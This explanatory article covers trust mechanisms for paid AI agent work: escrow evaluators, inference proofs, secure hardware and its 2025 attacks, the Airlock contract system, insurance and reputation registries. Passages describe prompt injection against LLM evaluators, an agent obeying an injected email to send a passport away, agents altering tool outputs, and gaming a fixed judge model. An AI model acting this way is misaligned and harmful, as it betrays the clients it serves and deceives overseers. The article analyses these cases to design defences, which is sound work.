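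Clients can offer bribes too. A false rejection saves the client $100, and the client gains more if it also receives the provider's forfeited deposit. This is a reason to destroy forfeited deposits or send them elsewhere. Even the evaluator's normal fee can bias its decision. In the sample code for ERC-8183, the evaluator earns its fee only by approving, so it earns nothing for finding that a table is bad.

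Mao and colleagues list four ways to attack an evaluator, along with possible defences.

| Attack | On the $100 job | Defence | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct bribery | The provider pays the evaluator privately to approve a bad table | A stake that the evaluator forfeits for misconduct | Someone has to discover and prove the bribe or the false approval |
| Sybil cluster | One attacker registers many evaluators to raise its chance of selection | A random choice of several evaluators, with a stake for each | An attacker with enough money can still buy a large share of the pool |
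| Collusion with the provider | One party runs both the provider and the evaluator | Secure hardware that attests to independence, and monitoring for unusual approval patterns | A contract can tell two addresses apart but not two owners |
| Substitution | An attacker sees the assignment coming and slips in its own evaluator | Random selection that nobody can predict but anyone can check | The attacker can still win the draw by chance |

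Most of these are possible threats inferred from the protocols' designs. In their survey, Mao and colleagues list colluding evaluators who drain escrow among the less well documented threats, which is unsurprising while so little money passes through escrow contracts.

Drawing evaluators at random helps against several of the attacks. One team in the ERC-8183 thread built a system that draws evaluators from a pool, favoring those who stake more. New evaluators wait about a day before they can receive jobs. A client then can't appoint itself, and a provider can't count on judging its own work. An attacker who holds a fifth of a large pool would control a single evaluator in 20% of draws, a majority of three in about 10%, and a majority of seven in about 3%. The team was running the system on a test network with free tokens, so the trial provides no evidence about bribery with real money.

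Tomašev and colleagues warn that a provider could use prompt injection instead of a bribe if the evaluator is a language model, and an attack that works on one copy of a model will probably work on a panel of copies.

Most of these defences also need someone to judge the evaluator, because the system cannot confiscate a stake until someone rules that the approval was false. Kleros allows appeals, and the arbitrator proposed for ERC-8183 would serve the same purpose, but these judges can also take bribes, and someone has to pay them. If each juror costs $15, a panel of three followed by an appeal to seven costs $150, which is more than the price of the job.

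## Checking the work: proofs, secure hardware and insurance

Paying ten jurors $15 each to judge a $100 job costs $150, more than the job itself, so agents that do not know each other need cheaper ways to check work. The methods they can use depend on the task.

| Way of checking | Tasks that suit it | In the data-cleaning job |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the work and compare | A fixed program that always gives the same output | Only the steps that ordinary code performs |
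| Run a formal test on the result | Sorting a list, or writing code that has to pass set tests | Valid postcode formats, no identical rows |
| Verify a cryptographic proof | Running a known program or model on a known input | Whether the provider used the model it advertised |
| Ask for a judgement | Essays, designs, advice | Whether two similar records belong to one customer |

The data-cleaning job can be checked partly by formal tests, partly by rerunning it and partly by judgement. Formal tests are the cheapest, but invented postcodes can pass them. Rerunning a language model costs about as much as the first run, and it may produce a different table because models usually pick their words partly at random. Deciding whether "J. Smith" and "John Smith" at one address are the same person takes judgement.

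The client can reduce the work of judging by checking a random sample. If 5% of the records are wrong, a sample of 60 will contain at least one error with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If 1% are wrong, the probability falls to about 45%. The client has to draw the sample after delivery, since a provider that knew it in advance could correct only those 60 records.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

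Suppose the provider cleans 10,000 records one at a time with a published program, and the client reruns the program and gets a different table. A judge could run the whole program again. If the judge is a smart contract, this is expensive, because many computers on the blockchain repeat every calculation. Dispute by bisection leaves the judge only one step to run:

1. The two sides agree on the hash of the data at the start and disagree on the hash at the end.
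2. The provider gives the hash of its data after record 5,000.
3. If the client has the same hash at that point, the disagreement began in the second half. If not, it began in the first half.
4. The two sides halve the disputed stretch again and again until one record is left. This takes at most 14 rounds, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384.
5. The judge processes that single record, starting from the last state that both sides accept, and sees whose hash is right.

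A computation with a trillion steps would need only 40 rounds. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum, uses a version of this method to settle disputes about its results.

If each side has a day for each move, 14 rounds of two moves can take up to four weeks. The rules have to treat a missed deadline as a defeat, or the losing side would stop answering. Somebody also has to rerun the work to notice an error, and the program has to give exactly the same result on both machines. Language models often give different results even with the randomness switched off, because graphics chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, so two honest parties would have different hashes.

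### Proving which model ran

A proof of inference lets the client check that the provider ran a trained model correctly on an input, without rerunning the model. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Like a hash, the commitment fixes the weights without revealing them. The provider then runs the model, expresses the run as a very large system of equations and computes a short proof that the equations hold. The client checks the proof against the commitment, the input and the output. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing more about the weights.

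A provider that advertises an expensive public model but secretly runs a cheap one cannot produce a valid proof. With a private model, however, the client learns only that the provider used the weights it committed to, not whether they are any good.

Producing the proof takes far longer than running the model. *ZKTorch* (2025) reports 599 seconds to prove a run of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, and 12 seconds to check the proof. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports proving times of about 73 seconds for the small GPT-2 and 150 to 158 seconds for the medium one, on inputs of only four tokens (a token is a word or part of one). *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, on Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters and found that it took 388 seconds to prove a run and 2.4 seconds to check the proof.

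The newest systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter per token on a model with 32 billion parameters, or about 15 to 25 seconds for 1,000 tokens. This is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, but part of the gain comes from a better graphics card, and *Sable* does not hide the weights. FlashProve, another 2026 system, includes zero knowledge and takes a similar time for each parameter that the model actually uses.

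Other designs save time by proving less. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) has the provider prove only a sample of the model's layers, and reports one run on a 70-billion-parameter model. Any sampled layer can expose a provider that swaps the whole model, but if the provider tampers with just one of 80 layers, a random sample of eight catches it only 10% of the time. The lightweight method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes about 6 milliseconds to commit to a run and 12 to verify it, but its security rests on an assumption about how separable different models' internal values are, not on standard cryptography.

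In mid-2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still described proofs for realistic language models as early-stage infrastructure. Even with an instant proof, the client would not know whether the table was any good, because the proof shows only that the advertised model produced it.

### Secure hardware and remote attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) offers similar assurance at much lower cost. It is a part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates, so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read or alter what runs there. The client can check from a distance what is running, through a procedure called remote attestation:

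1. The client sends the provider's machine a fresh random number.
2. The processor hashes the program that it has loaded. This hash is the measurement.
3. The hardware signs the measurement, together with the random number and a public key that belongs to the program. The signing key carries a certificate that leads back to the chip's maker.
4. The client checks the signature and the certificate, and compares the measurement with the hash of the program it expects.
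5. The client encrypts the customer records with the program's public key, so that only this program can open them.

These steps could let the client confirm that the provider runs a published program that deletes the records after the job. The overhead can be small. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that language models lost 4% to 8% of their throughput on NVIDIA's H100 chips in secure mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports a loss on the newer B200 of 1% to 3% with careful configuration and 30% to 40% with standard settings.

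#### The attacks of 2025

All of this depends on nobody extracting the signing key. In autumn 2025, researchers published attacks that extract it with cheap equipment. WireTap worked on servers with older DDR4 memory, and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to current DDR5 servers. The TEE.fail device sits between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted traffic. Its second-hand parts cost less than $1,000, while earlier estimates for such equipment were about $170,000.

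The attack exploits a shortcut in how server chips encrypt memory. The same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted text, so an attacker who controls the operating system can record the encrypted text of known values and recognise them later. By watching a single signing operation, the team recovered an attestation key from an Intel machine that the verification system rated as fully up to date. With that key they could sign an attestation for any program on any computer, including one with no protection. They also passed off one computer's NVIDIA attestation as another's, and extracted signing keys from a protected environment on AMD's newest server chips.

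Neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope, and according to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change the encryption in existing chips. AMD takes the same position. Both companies assume that data centre operators keep intruders away from the machines. That may be reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company. But an unknown provider that attests to a server in its own office has physical access to it, and the client has reason to distrust that provider.

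Some blockchain projects have responded by accepting only machines in known secure locations, but a machine's location is hard to prove. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of Ritual, a company that uses this hardware, points out that the standard attestation from Google's secure virtual machines carried no signature tying the machine to a Google building. Someone could run the same published firmware at home and get an attestation that looked identical. Intel has designed an endorsement that lets a machine's operator vouch for it, but the tools had not shipped when the post appeared.

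If five operators run the same job, one honest operator is enough to reveal that another has tampered with the result. But all five would also hold the customer records, and any of them could leak the data.

### A proof before every action

Attestation shows which program is running, but people can't tell from a language model's program what the agent will do next. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) therefore checks the agent's actions one at a time. The agent runs inside an isolated environment called the Airlock and can reach the outside world only through the tools listed in the contract. Each tool call must include a machine-checkable proof that it respects the contract, and the Airlock refuses any call without a valid proof.

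In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The Airlock holds the family's passport and a €300 escrow, the agency's payment. Three clauses have to hold at every moment:

- The agent commits no more than €2,000 to the trip, fees included.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 from an "expert", which here is a language model with a prompt that both sides fixed when they signed.

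The agency's agent tries to book the Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The Airlock rejects the booking because the hotel has no rating. The expert then rates it 5, and asking again returns the same recorded rating. The agent chooses the Aurora instead, which is rated 8, and commits €900. Later it reads an email telling it to send the passport to an outside address, and tries to do so. The Airlock blocks this too, without having to recognise the email as an attack. When the agent claims payment early, the claim fails because the visa is still pending. Once the consulate has granted the visa and the agent has booked all three nights, the agent proves that the goal holds and the Airlock releases the €300 without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the escrow back.

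The Airlock writes the statement that the agent has to prove. In simplified form it is

∀*s*′: *D*(*s*, *s*′) ⇒ *C*(*s*′).

Here *s* is the situation before the call, *D* lists every situation *s*′ that the tool could bring about, and *C* means that all clauses hold. The proof must cover every *s* consistent with what the agent can see. With €900 committed, a further booking capped at €1,000 can bring the total to at most €1,900, and the proof is one line of arithmetic. A booking capped at €1,200 could bring the total to €2,100, so the statement is false and no proof exists. For harder clauses, the agent may need a long search to find a proof, but checking it remains easy for the Airlock.

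Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the clauses hold throughout for any agent, including a malicious one, if certain assumptions are true. They wrote the definitions and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. They report no tests with working agents, and the travel session is only an illustration. Nobody yet knows how often agents would find the proofs in time, or what resources that would take. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that a future test should count completed tasks as well as violations, since an Airlock that refused everything would allow no violations but complete no tasks.

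The assumptions leave three things for the family to trust:

- **The tools.** Their descriptions have to cover everything they can do. If a hotel can charge more than the booking's cap, the records show a trip within budget while the family pays extra.
- **The wording.** A contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring that the dates match. A hotel could also write its description to please the expert model.
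- **The Airlock.** Its proof checker has to be sound and its isolation complete. Ciliberto and colleagues write that anyone may host it, because the parties verify by attestation what runs and not who runs it. The 2025 attacks undercut this. An agency that hosted the Airlock on its own server might forge the attestation and copy the passport, so the host should be a neutral party with guarded machines.

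A similar contract could help protect the client with the customer records by forbidding sending them anywhere else and requiring a log entry for every deleted row. The two sides would again have to appoint an expert to judge whether the table is "clean", and that expert has the same weaknesses as an evaluator in an escrow contract. Because the two sides fix the expert's model and prompt in advance, the provider could practise on a copy until a poor table passed.

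### Paying users when an agent breaks a promise

Some failures will get past every check, which leaves the question of who pays for them. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the provider pays out of money it has set aside. Although the paper calls this insurance, there is no insurance company and the user pays no premium.

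The provider registers a promise in a smart contract, such as "the agent will email only the addresses on this list". It sets the payout for a violation, say 0.1 ether, and deposits a reserve of perhaps 1 ether. While the agent works, software around it records each tool call and each permission the user gives. After each record, the software signs a hash of the log so far and sends it to the user, so the agent cannot change earlier records without detection. Tampering is a real concern because in an investigation of a 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, agents had altered what their tools returned in about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators reviewed.

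A user who believes the agent broke the promise files a claim and posts a bond. The provider has three days to hand the full log to an independent verifier, which compares it with the signed hashes and applies the rule. If the log shows a violation, or is missing or altered, the user receives the payout and the bond back. Otherwise the provider keeps the bond.

The researchers tried 16 claims on a live blockchain, where recording a session cost less than a cent. They then measured how often the rules caught violations in three existing benchmarks.

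| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Caught with ordinary logs | Caught with fuller logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (hidden attacks) | 427 | 93% | Not tested |
| τ³-bench (customer service) | 274 | 18% | 60% |
| ClawsBench (office work) | 8 | 38% | 38% |
| All | 709 | 64% | 80% |

The overall rates overstate how well the system works, because most of the runs come from AgentDojo and the researchers knew its attacks when they wrote the rules. One rule forbade sending the exact phishing link that the benchmark uses. A provider drafting promises would not know the attacks in advance, so the customer-service figures are probably a better guide. Those figures improved when the agent recorded the customer's consent as structured data instead of leaving it in the conversation.

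With fuller logs, the rules also raised false alarms in 7.4% of the runs without a violation. In one case, they flagged an email of hotel details to a user's wife because her address was not on the approved list, even though the user had asked for the email and given her address in the request. If the same rate held for the data-cleaning job, a provider that promised to pay $500 per violation would lose an average of $37 per honest job to mistaken claims, nearly all of its $40 profit.

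The system assumes that the provider installs the recording software honestly. A provider could also deliberately break a promise in sessions with itself and claim back its own reserve before real victims file claims. With a reserve of 1 ether and payouts of 0.1 ether, ten such claims would empty the reserve. The system also covers only rules that a program can check, so it can cover a promise not to send customer records to outsiders but not a promise to clean them well.

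### Bringing in an underwriter

The Agentic Risk Standard (ARS) adds an underwriter, an outside party that takes on risk for a fee. *Quantifying Trust*, by Hua and colleagues, distinguishes jobs by what the client hands over in advance. Ordinary escrow is enough when only the provider's fee is at risk, and the paper would put the data-cleaning job in this group. An agent that trades or exchanges money needs the client's funds before anyone can judge the result. For that kind of job, the client pays the underwriter a premium, and the provider posts collateral that it forfeits if it causes a covered loss.

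In one example, a user wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. The provider's $2 fee goes into escrow, the underwriter charges 20 cents and the provider posts $1 as collateral. The provider then submits a bank receipt, and an evaluator compares it with the signed agreement. If the evaluator finds a covered failure, the user files a claim and the underwriter pays the loss up to an agreed limit. If the provider refuses to post collateral, the user can still go ahead without cover.

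The premium in their model is *p*(*M* − *D*)(1 + *λ*), where *p* is the estimated chance of failure, *M* the sum at risk, *D* the collateral and *λ* a margin for costs and profit. For $1,000 at risk, a 5% chance of failure, $400 of collateral and a 20% margin, the client pays a premium of 0.05 × $600 × 1.2 = $36.

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 such jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. When the underwriter knew each provider's true risk, the results depended heavily on the margin:

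- With no margin, users bought cover for 45% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter finished 1,412 in debt.
- With a 10% margin, the underwriter finished 3,419 ahead.
- With a 100% margin, users bought cover for only 13% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%.

The loss figures leave out the premiums, so users gained less than these percentages suggest. Demands for collateral also prevented between 12% and 23% of failures, because some providers refused and the deal fell through. But the simulation assumed that all providers, honest or not, become less willing as the collateral rises. The result follows from that assumption, so it is little evidence of whether collateral drives away cheats in particular.

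Misjudging risk did far more damage than a thin margin. When the underwriter mistook every dangerous job for a safe one, cover became so cheap that users bought it for 82% of jobs, and the underwriter ended 67,483 in debt, which would have made its promises to pay worthless. The simulated failures were also independent, whereas a flaw in a popular model could make thousands of agents fail in the same week.

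Real underwriters would need data to estimate *p*. Each simulated user looked at 100 of the provider's past transactions before deciding whether to buy cover, but a new provider has none.

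## Reputation systems

A client that can look up a provider's past jobs may not need an underwriter. If cheating once would lose the provider enough future work, the provider does better by delivering, even when the client pays first. How well this works depends mainly on how easily the provider can start again under another name and whether the record is genuine.

### When a good record is worth keeping

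Suppose a provider gets one $100 job per period and every client pays in advance. An honest provider earns $40 a period. A provider that takes the money and delivers nothing earns $100, or $60 more, but clients see the bad entry in its record and stop hiring it. The provider then pays κ for a new name, earns nothing for *n* periods because nobody will prepay a newcomer, and after that gets jobs as before.

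Let δ be the value today of a dollar that arrives next period. Cheating costs κ now, 40δ from the next period, 40δ² from the one after that, and so on. Honesty pays at least as well as cheating when

60 ≤ κ + 40(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ).

If δ is 0.9, one idle period costs a cheating provider $36, so a new name has to cost at least $24 to deter cheating. Two idle periods cost $36 + $32.40 = $68.40, which is enough even if names are free. Comparing long-run earnings gives the same answer. Steady honest work is worth 40/(1 − 0.9) = $400 today. Cheating every second period for $100 each time is worth about $526, but only $369 if the provider has to sit out two periods after each theft.

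Records work less well when jobs are rare, because the next job is far away and δ is low. When δ is below 0.6, even permanent exclusion costs the provider less than $60. A provider that plans to leave the market has no later work to lose. Unreported cheating also weakens the penalty. With two idle periods and free names, clients would have to record at least 88% of thefts (60/68.4) to keep the provider honest.

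### Cheap names and honest newcomers

A cheat on an open network sits idle for two periods only because clients refuse to prepay providers without a record, since nobody can order it to stop working. A provider with a bad record can drop its name and start again under a new one, which is known as whitewashing. Clients cannot tell a whitewasher from a real newcomer, so newcomers have to wait too. At δ = 0.9, two idle periods at the start cost an honest provider $40 + $36 = $76, almost a fifth of the $400 its work would otherwise be worth. Clients also lose the $40 they would have gained from each missed job.

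In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which players can change names for free. They found that distrust of newcomers causes an unavoidable loss for the whole community, and that no stable arrangement does much better than making newcomers earn their standing.

On the $100 job, an entry fee of $60 would make idle periods unnecessary. It would cost the newcomer less than the $76, and somebody would receive the money, whereas the value of an idle period is lost. But a fee keeps out providers that can't raise the money or aren't sure they will find clients. Friedman and Resnick's other suggestion was to give each person a single free name that they cannot replace. For agents, this requires identity binding, since one principal can run thousands of them.

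### Why a better record can make cheating more tempting

The inequality assumes that the provider gets the same job every period. In practice, a good record attracts more work, and a dishonest provider can choose when to cheat. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this with two numbers between 0 and 1, the agent's average score and the length of its record, in which recent work counts for more. Together they determine how much business clients give the agent. In the numerical examples, this amount is the square root of the product of the two numbers, so an agent with a score of 0.9 attracts 0.3 units of business if its record length is 0.1, and 0.9 units if its record length is 0.9.

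In each period the agent can work honestly or betray its clients. If it works honestly, it earns a fee *f* on each dollar of business and decides how much effort to spend on quality. More effort costs money now but raises the agent's score later. If it betrays its clients, it takes a share θ of everything they have entrusted to it, then pays κ to re-enter the market with almost no record.

More business therefore raises both the future income that a betrayal would destroy and the amount that the agent could steal. If records change slowly, the second effect is larger when

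θ > *f*/(1 − δ).

The right-hand side is today's value of earning the fee on one dollar of business in every future period. With the paper's baseline values of θ = 0.7 and *f* = 0.06, and δ = 0.9, it is 60 cents. Each extra dollar of business then adds 70 cents to the possible theft but only 60 cents to the value of staying honest. Under the formula for this case, an agent stays honest until its business passes about 45% of the largest possible level, after which it gains more by taking the money and disappearing. At δ = 0.95 the right-hand side is $1.20, which exceeds the 70 cents, so a better record makes the agent more reliable.

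Under this condition, the data-cleaning provider is safer to deal with. It keeps $40 of every $100 as profit, so a dollar of regular business is worth $4 to it, and it can steal at most $1. An agent that trades its clients' money for a 6% fee is riskier, and a long record of honest small trades is weaker evidence of how it will handle a large one.

Gatta and colleagues also find that betrayal is generally more attractive if the cheat can keep its name and long history with only a lower score than if it has to start over. This is a problem for any system that shows only an average score, because one theft after 1,000 good jobs hardly changes that average.

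#### What deposits add

In the model, an agent's deposit is a fixed share of the business it handles, and tying up the money costs the agent *a* per dollar each period. With the baseline values, δ = 0.9 and *a* = 0.03, a deposit of more than about 14% of the business reverses the effect above, so a better record discourages betrayal. In the numerical solution, a large enough deposit makes betrayal unprofitable at every combination of score and record length.

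If *a* is greater than 1 − δ, a larger deposit can make betrayal more tempting for an agent with a lot of business, because the deposit reduces its income from honest work. In the limit of very slow records, this effect never makes an honest agent cheat, as long as the fee exceeds the cost of the deposit. Gatta and colleagues leave larger deposits for future work.

Deposits also reduce quality, because an agent that earns less from additional business has less reason to work hard for a better score. The paper therefore recommends the smallest deposit that deters betrayal. These results describe a model, not real agents, and the model assumes that ratings reflect the quality of the work, which is a strong assumption where anyone can post ratings.

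### Weighting ratings by who gives them

A plain average of ratings gives a fake account as much influence as a regular client. EigenTrust gives more weight to ratings from agents that others trust. Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published it in 2003 for file-sharing networks.

Each agent *i* divides one unit of trust among the agents it has dealt with, in proportion to its good experiences minus its bad ones (a negative balance counts as zero). Let *c*ᵢⱼ be the share that goes to agent *j*. An agent's global score *t*ⱼ is then the sum of the shares it receives, each multiplied by the score of the agent that gives it:

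*t*ⱼ = Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ *t*ᵢ.

Suppose agent A has had three good jobs with B and one with C. B has had one good job with A and one with C, and C has dealt only with A.

| Trust given by | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 0 | – |

The calculation starts with a score of 1/3 for each agent. After one round, A has 0.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 0.5, while B and C have 0.25 each. After further rounds, the scores settle at 0.42 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.26 for C. A scores highest because C passes its whole score to A and B passes half.

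Suppose C cheats by creating a fake agent, D, giving all its trust to D, and having D give all its trust back. Trust that flows from A and B to C can no longer leave C and D, so after enough rounds the pair holds all of it. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party gains influence through many identities that it secretly controls. The fake identities are called Sybils.

EigenTrust counters this by returning a fixed share of all trust to a few agents that everyone trusts from the start. If 20% goes back to A in each round, C scores 0.22 without the fake agent D and 0.32 with it. C and D then hold 58% of the trust between them. This prevents a complete takeover, but C still gains by creating D.

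#### Which formulas can resist Sybils

*Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman, 2005) showed that this weakness extends well beyond EigenTrust. A reputation function is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on which agent is which. No symmetric function that gives agents different scores can be Sybilproof. An attacker can copy the entire network using fake identities, including a counterpart to the top-rated agent. Since the copy has the same pattern of ratings, the function must give the counterpart the same score as the original.

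A function can do better if it measures trust from a starting point that the attacker can't copy, such as the client asking for the score. EigenTrust with trusted agents also has a fixed starting point, but it counts the same trust again every time it passes between C and D. Maximum flow avoids this by treating each link as a pipe with limited capacity and computing how much trust can flow from the client to the provider. A cheat can't increase the flow through a narrow pipe by connecting more identities behind it. The cheat can still lower other agents' scores by withdrawing its own links to them, so maximum flow protects scores better than it protects rankings.

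*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies this idea to payments. In its example, two honest agents each extend 10 units of trust to a cheat, which creates fake identities and links them with capacities of 1,000. The honest agents can lose no more than 20 units in total. Before a payment goes through, a smart contract checks that the paths from client to provider have enough free capacity and reserves it. Good or neutral feedback releases the capacity, while bad feedback uses it up permanently. If honest agents had extended $300 in total to a group of cheats, the group could take at most three prepaid $100 jobs, however many identities it used.

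A malicious client could exploit the same rule by leaving false complaints that destroy honest providers' capacity. AgentValve therefore gives a client capacity only after it has paid honest providers, and limits the length of each path. With paths of at most four links, each dollar attackers have paid can destroy at most $3 of capacity between honest agents.

In tests that combined Ethereum transaction data with artificial workloads, losses stayed within the limit under attacks with up to 10,000 fake identities. Approving an ordinary payment cost about 4 to 21 cents, which is acceptable for a $100 job but not for a one-cent lookup. Somebody still has to choose a set of honest agents for the system to start from. A newcomer also has to obtain its first capacity, for example by paying one of these agents a fee, so the burden that Friedman and Resnick identified remains.

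### The three registries of ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is the main attempt to give agents a public record that no company controls. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed it in August 2025, and its contracts went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026. It has three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a registration file. The file contains a name, a description and the addresses of the agent's services, such as an A2A agent card.
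- The reputation registry stores ratings. A client submits a number and up to two tags that name what it measures, such as uptime, and can link to a file with more detail. The client can later mark a rating as revoked but cannot delete it, and anyone can post a response.
- The validation registry stores the results of independent checks, for instance from a validator that reran the job or verified a cryptographic proof. It was not yet running on any of the main networks in May 2026.

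The owner of a token can transfer it, so a cheat could buy an agent with a good record. An owner can also keep the token and replace the software. A developer in the discussion thread on *ERC-8004* pointed out that an agent's identity doesn't include the language model it uses, although a different model may behave quite differently. Someone replied that a validation service can check the model where it matters.

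Earlier versions put more limits on ratings. The first draft required the provider to authorise each client before that client could rate it. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, kept this rule and restricted scores to between 0 and 100. The deployed contracts have neither restriction. Authorisation would have kept out strangers who wanted to attack a competitor, but a provider could still have authorised its own fake clients and refused real ones. The later draft acknowledges that Sybil attacks remain possible and leaves it to others to build systems that judge the reviewers.

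### What the registries contained in May 2026

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined every registration and rating on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. It found 173,473 registered agents, most of which could not have taken a job. Zhang and colleagues put the number of registrations on such markets above 550,000 by October.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
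| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal of flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

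The study's abstract describes the services in the second row as "live", but they were only declared in the registration files, so even these low percentages may be too high. On Ethereum, 53% of the agents had no registration file. On BNB Smart Chain, most agents had a valid file, but more than half of them shared the same description of a trading agent. Some of the mass registration has an innocent explanation. For example, the platform Nookplot appears to have registered 6,975 agents and passed nearly all of them on to separate accounts.

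#### Ratings without jobs

Few ratings come with evidence that the reviewer ever hired the agent. Depending on the blockchain, between 98.7% and 100% of ratings contain neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never made the kind of stablecoin transfer that x402 uses. The registry does not check the proof-of-payment field, so filling it in does not show that a rating is honest. Flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings on Base that declared a proof of payment, the same share as among ratings with no evidence.

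Reviewers may also enter different kinds of numbers, even under the same tag, such as a score out of 5, a score out of 100 or an agent's revenue in dollars. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, which is meaningless when these are mixed.

A single new rating can change such an average to any target τ, because the contract accepts numbers of up to 38 digits. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, the rating needed is (*n* + 1)τ − *nm*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

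Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop this trick, but manipulation would still be cheap. An agent whose four ratings average 85 needs two ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90. The median agent on each blockchain needs only one, which is why the costs in the table are so low, and 68% to 88% of agents need five or fewer. Among agents on Base with traceable x402 income, the median income was 70 cents, about 259 times the cost of a fake rating.

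These figures apply to a client that averages every rating. The specification warns against this, and the summary function requires the caller to list the reviewers to include. But a client that meets a stranger has no obvious way to draw up that list. If the client uses the plain average, a whitewasher can buy a new record immediately. In the inequality, *n* then drops to zero and κ to a network fee plus a few cents, far below the $60 that the provider gains by cheating.

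#### How the study identified Sybils

A new blockchain account usually needs a little money for network fees before it can post a rating. The researchers traced each reviewer's first funding back through earlier funders and flagged reviewers whose money came from the same source, even on different blockchains. They did not count smart contracts as shared funders, because many unrelated people use the same contract.

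Shared funding suggests common control but does not prove it, and the researchers call the groups "candidate" campaigns. A currency exchange that sends withdrawals to thousands of customers could look like the organiser of a huge campaign, and the study mentions no step that removes exchange accounts. It has no confirmed list of Sybils to test the method on and gives no error rate, so the true shares could be lower. They could also be higher, because a careful attacker can fund each account from a different source.

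Some reviewers' behavior is harder to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 made no further transactions. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, and 73% of their scores were exactly 70.

A score of 70 is an odd way to promote an agent, and the flagged ratings had mixed effects. Among agents that also had other ratings, including the flagged ones raised the median score on Ethereum by 11 points, and by almost 16 points for agents with a valid file and a service, which are the ones a client might hire. It lowered the median by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain and made almost no difference on Base. Some of this activity may come from automated rating services or tests rather than fraud, but a client still can't treat thousands of ratings from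 a few sources as thousands of independent opinions. The study did not examine whether anyone lost money by relying on the scores.

### Repairs

The study recommends that the registry hide agents that fail a common test of whether they are active, and give each tag a fixed unit and range. It also recommends replacing the average with a median or trimmed mean and limiting each reviewer's contribution. To control a median, an attacker would need to supply about half of an agent's ratings. That would protect the agent with 1,552 ratings, but the average rated agent has between two and seven, so a handful of fake ratings would still control its median.

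Other proposals also put too much weight on the number of ratings. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* would halve the score of an agent with one rating and count the score in full only for agents with 1,024 or more. At the median fee on Base, 1,024 fake ratings cost about $2.80.

Requiring proof of a real payment is more promising. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared hotel reviews on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, with those on Expedia, where only customers who had booked could. Hotels with an independent competitor next door had relatively more bad reviews on TripAdvisor, as one would expect if some of those competitors wrote them.

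However, agents can pay themselves over x402 almost for free, so a payment makes a fake rating expensive only if some of the money goes to someone else. If an escrow service kept 2% of each $100 job, faking a record of 30 jobs would cost $60, the price of a new name that the inequality requires when there are no idle periods. Such a fee comes close to the study's recommendation that the cost of influencing a score should rise with the value that depends on it.

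The study also suggests a deposit that reviewers would forfeit after a successful dispute, which would again require an evaluator.

A default Sybil filter would group reviewers by their funder or by an attested identity and cap the influence of each group. Attackers would then have a reason to fund their accounts separately, while honest users whose platform set up their accounts would have to share one cap. Identity checks are harder to evade, but they require an issuer, which an open registry is meant to avoid.

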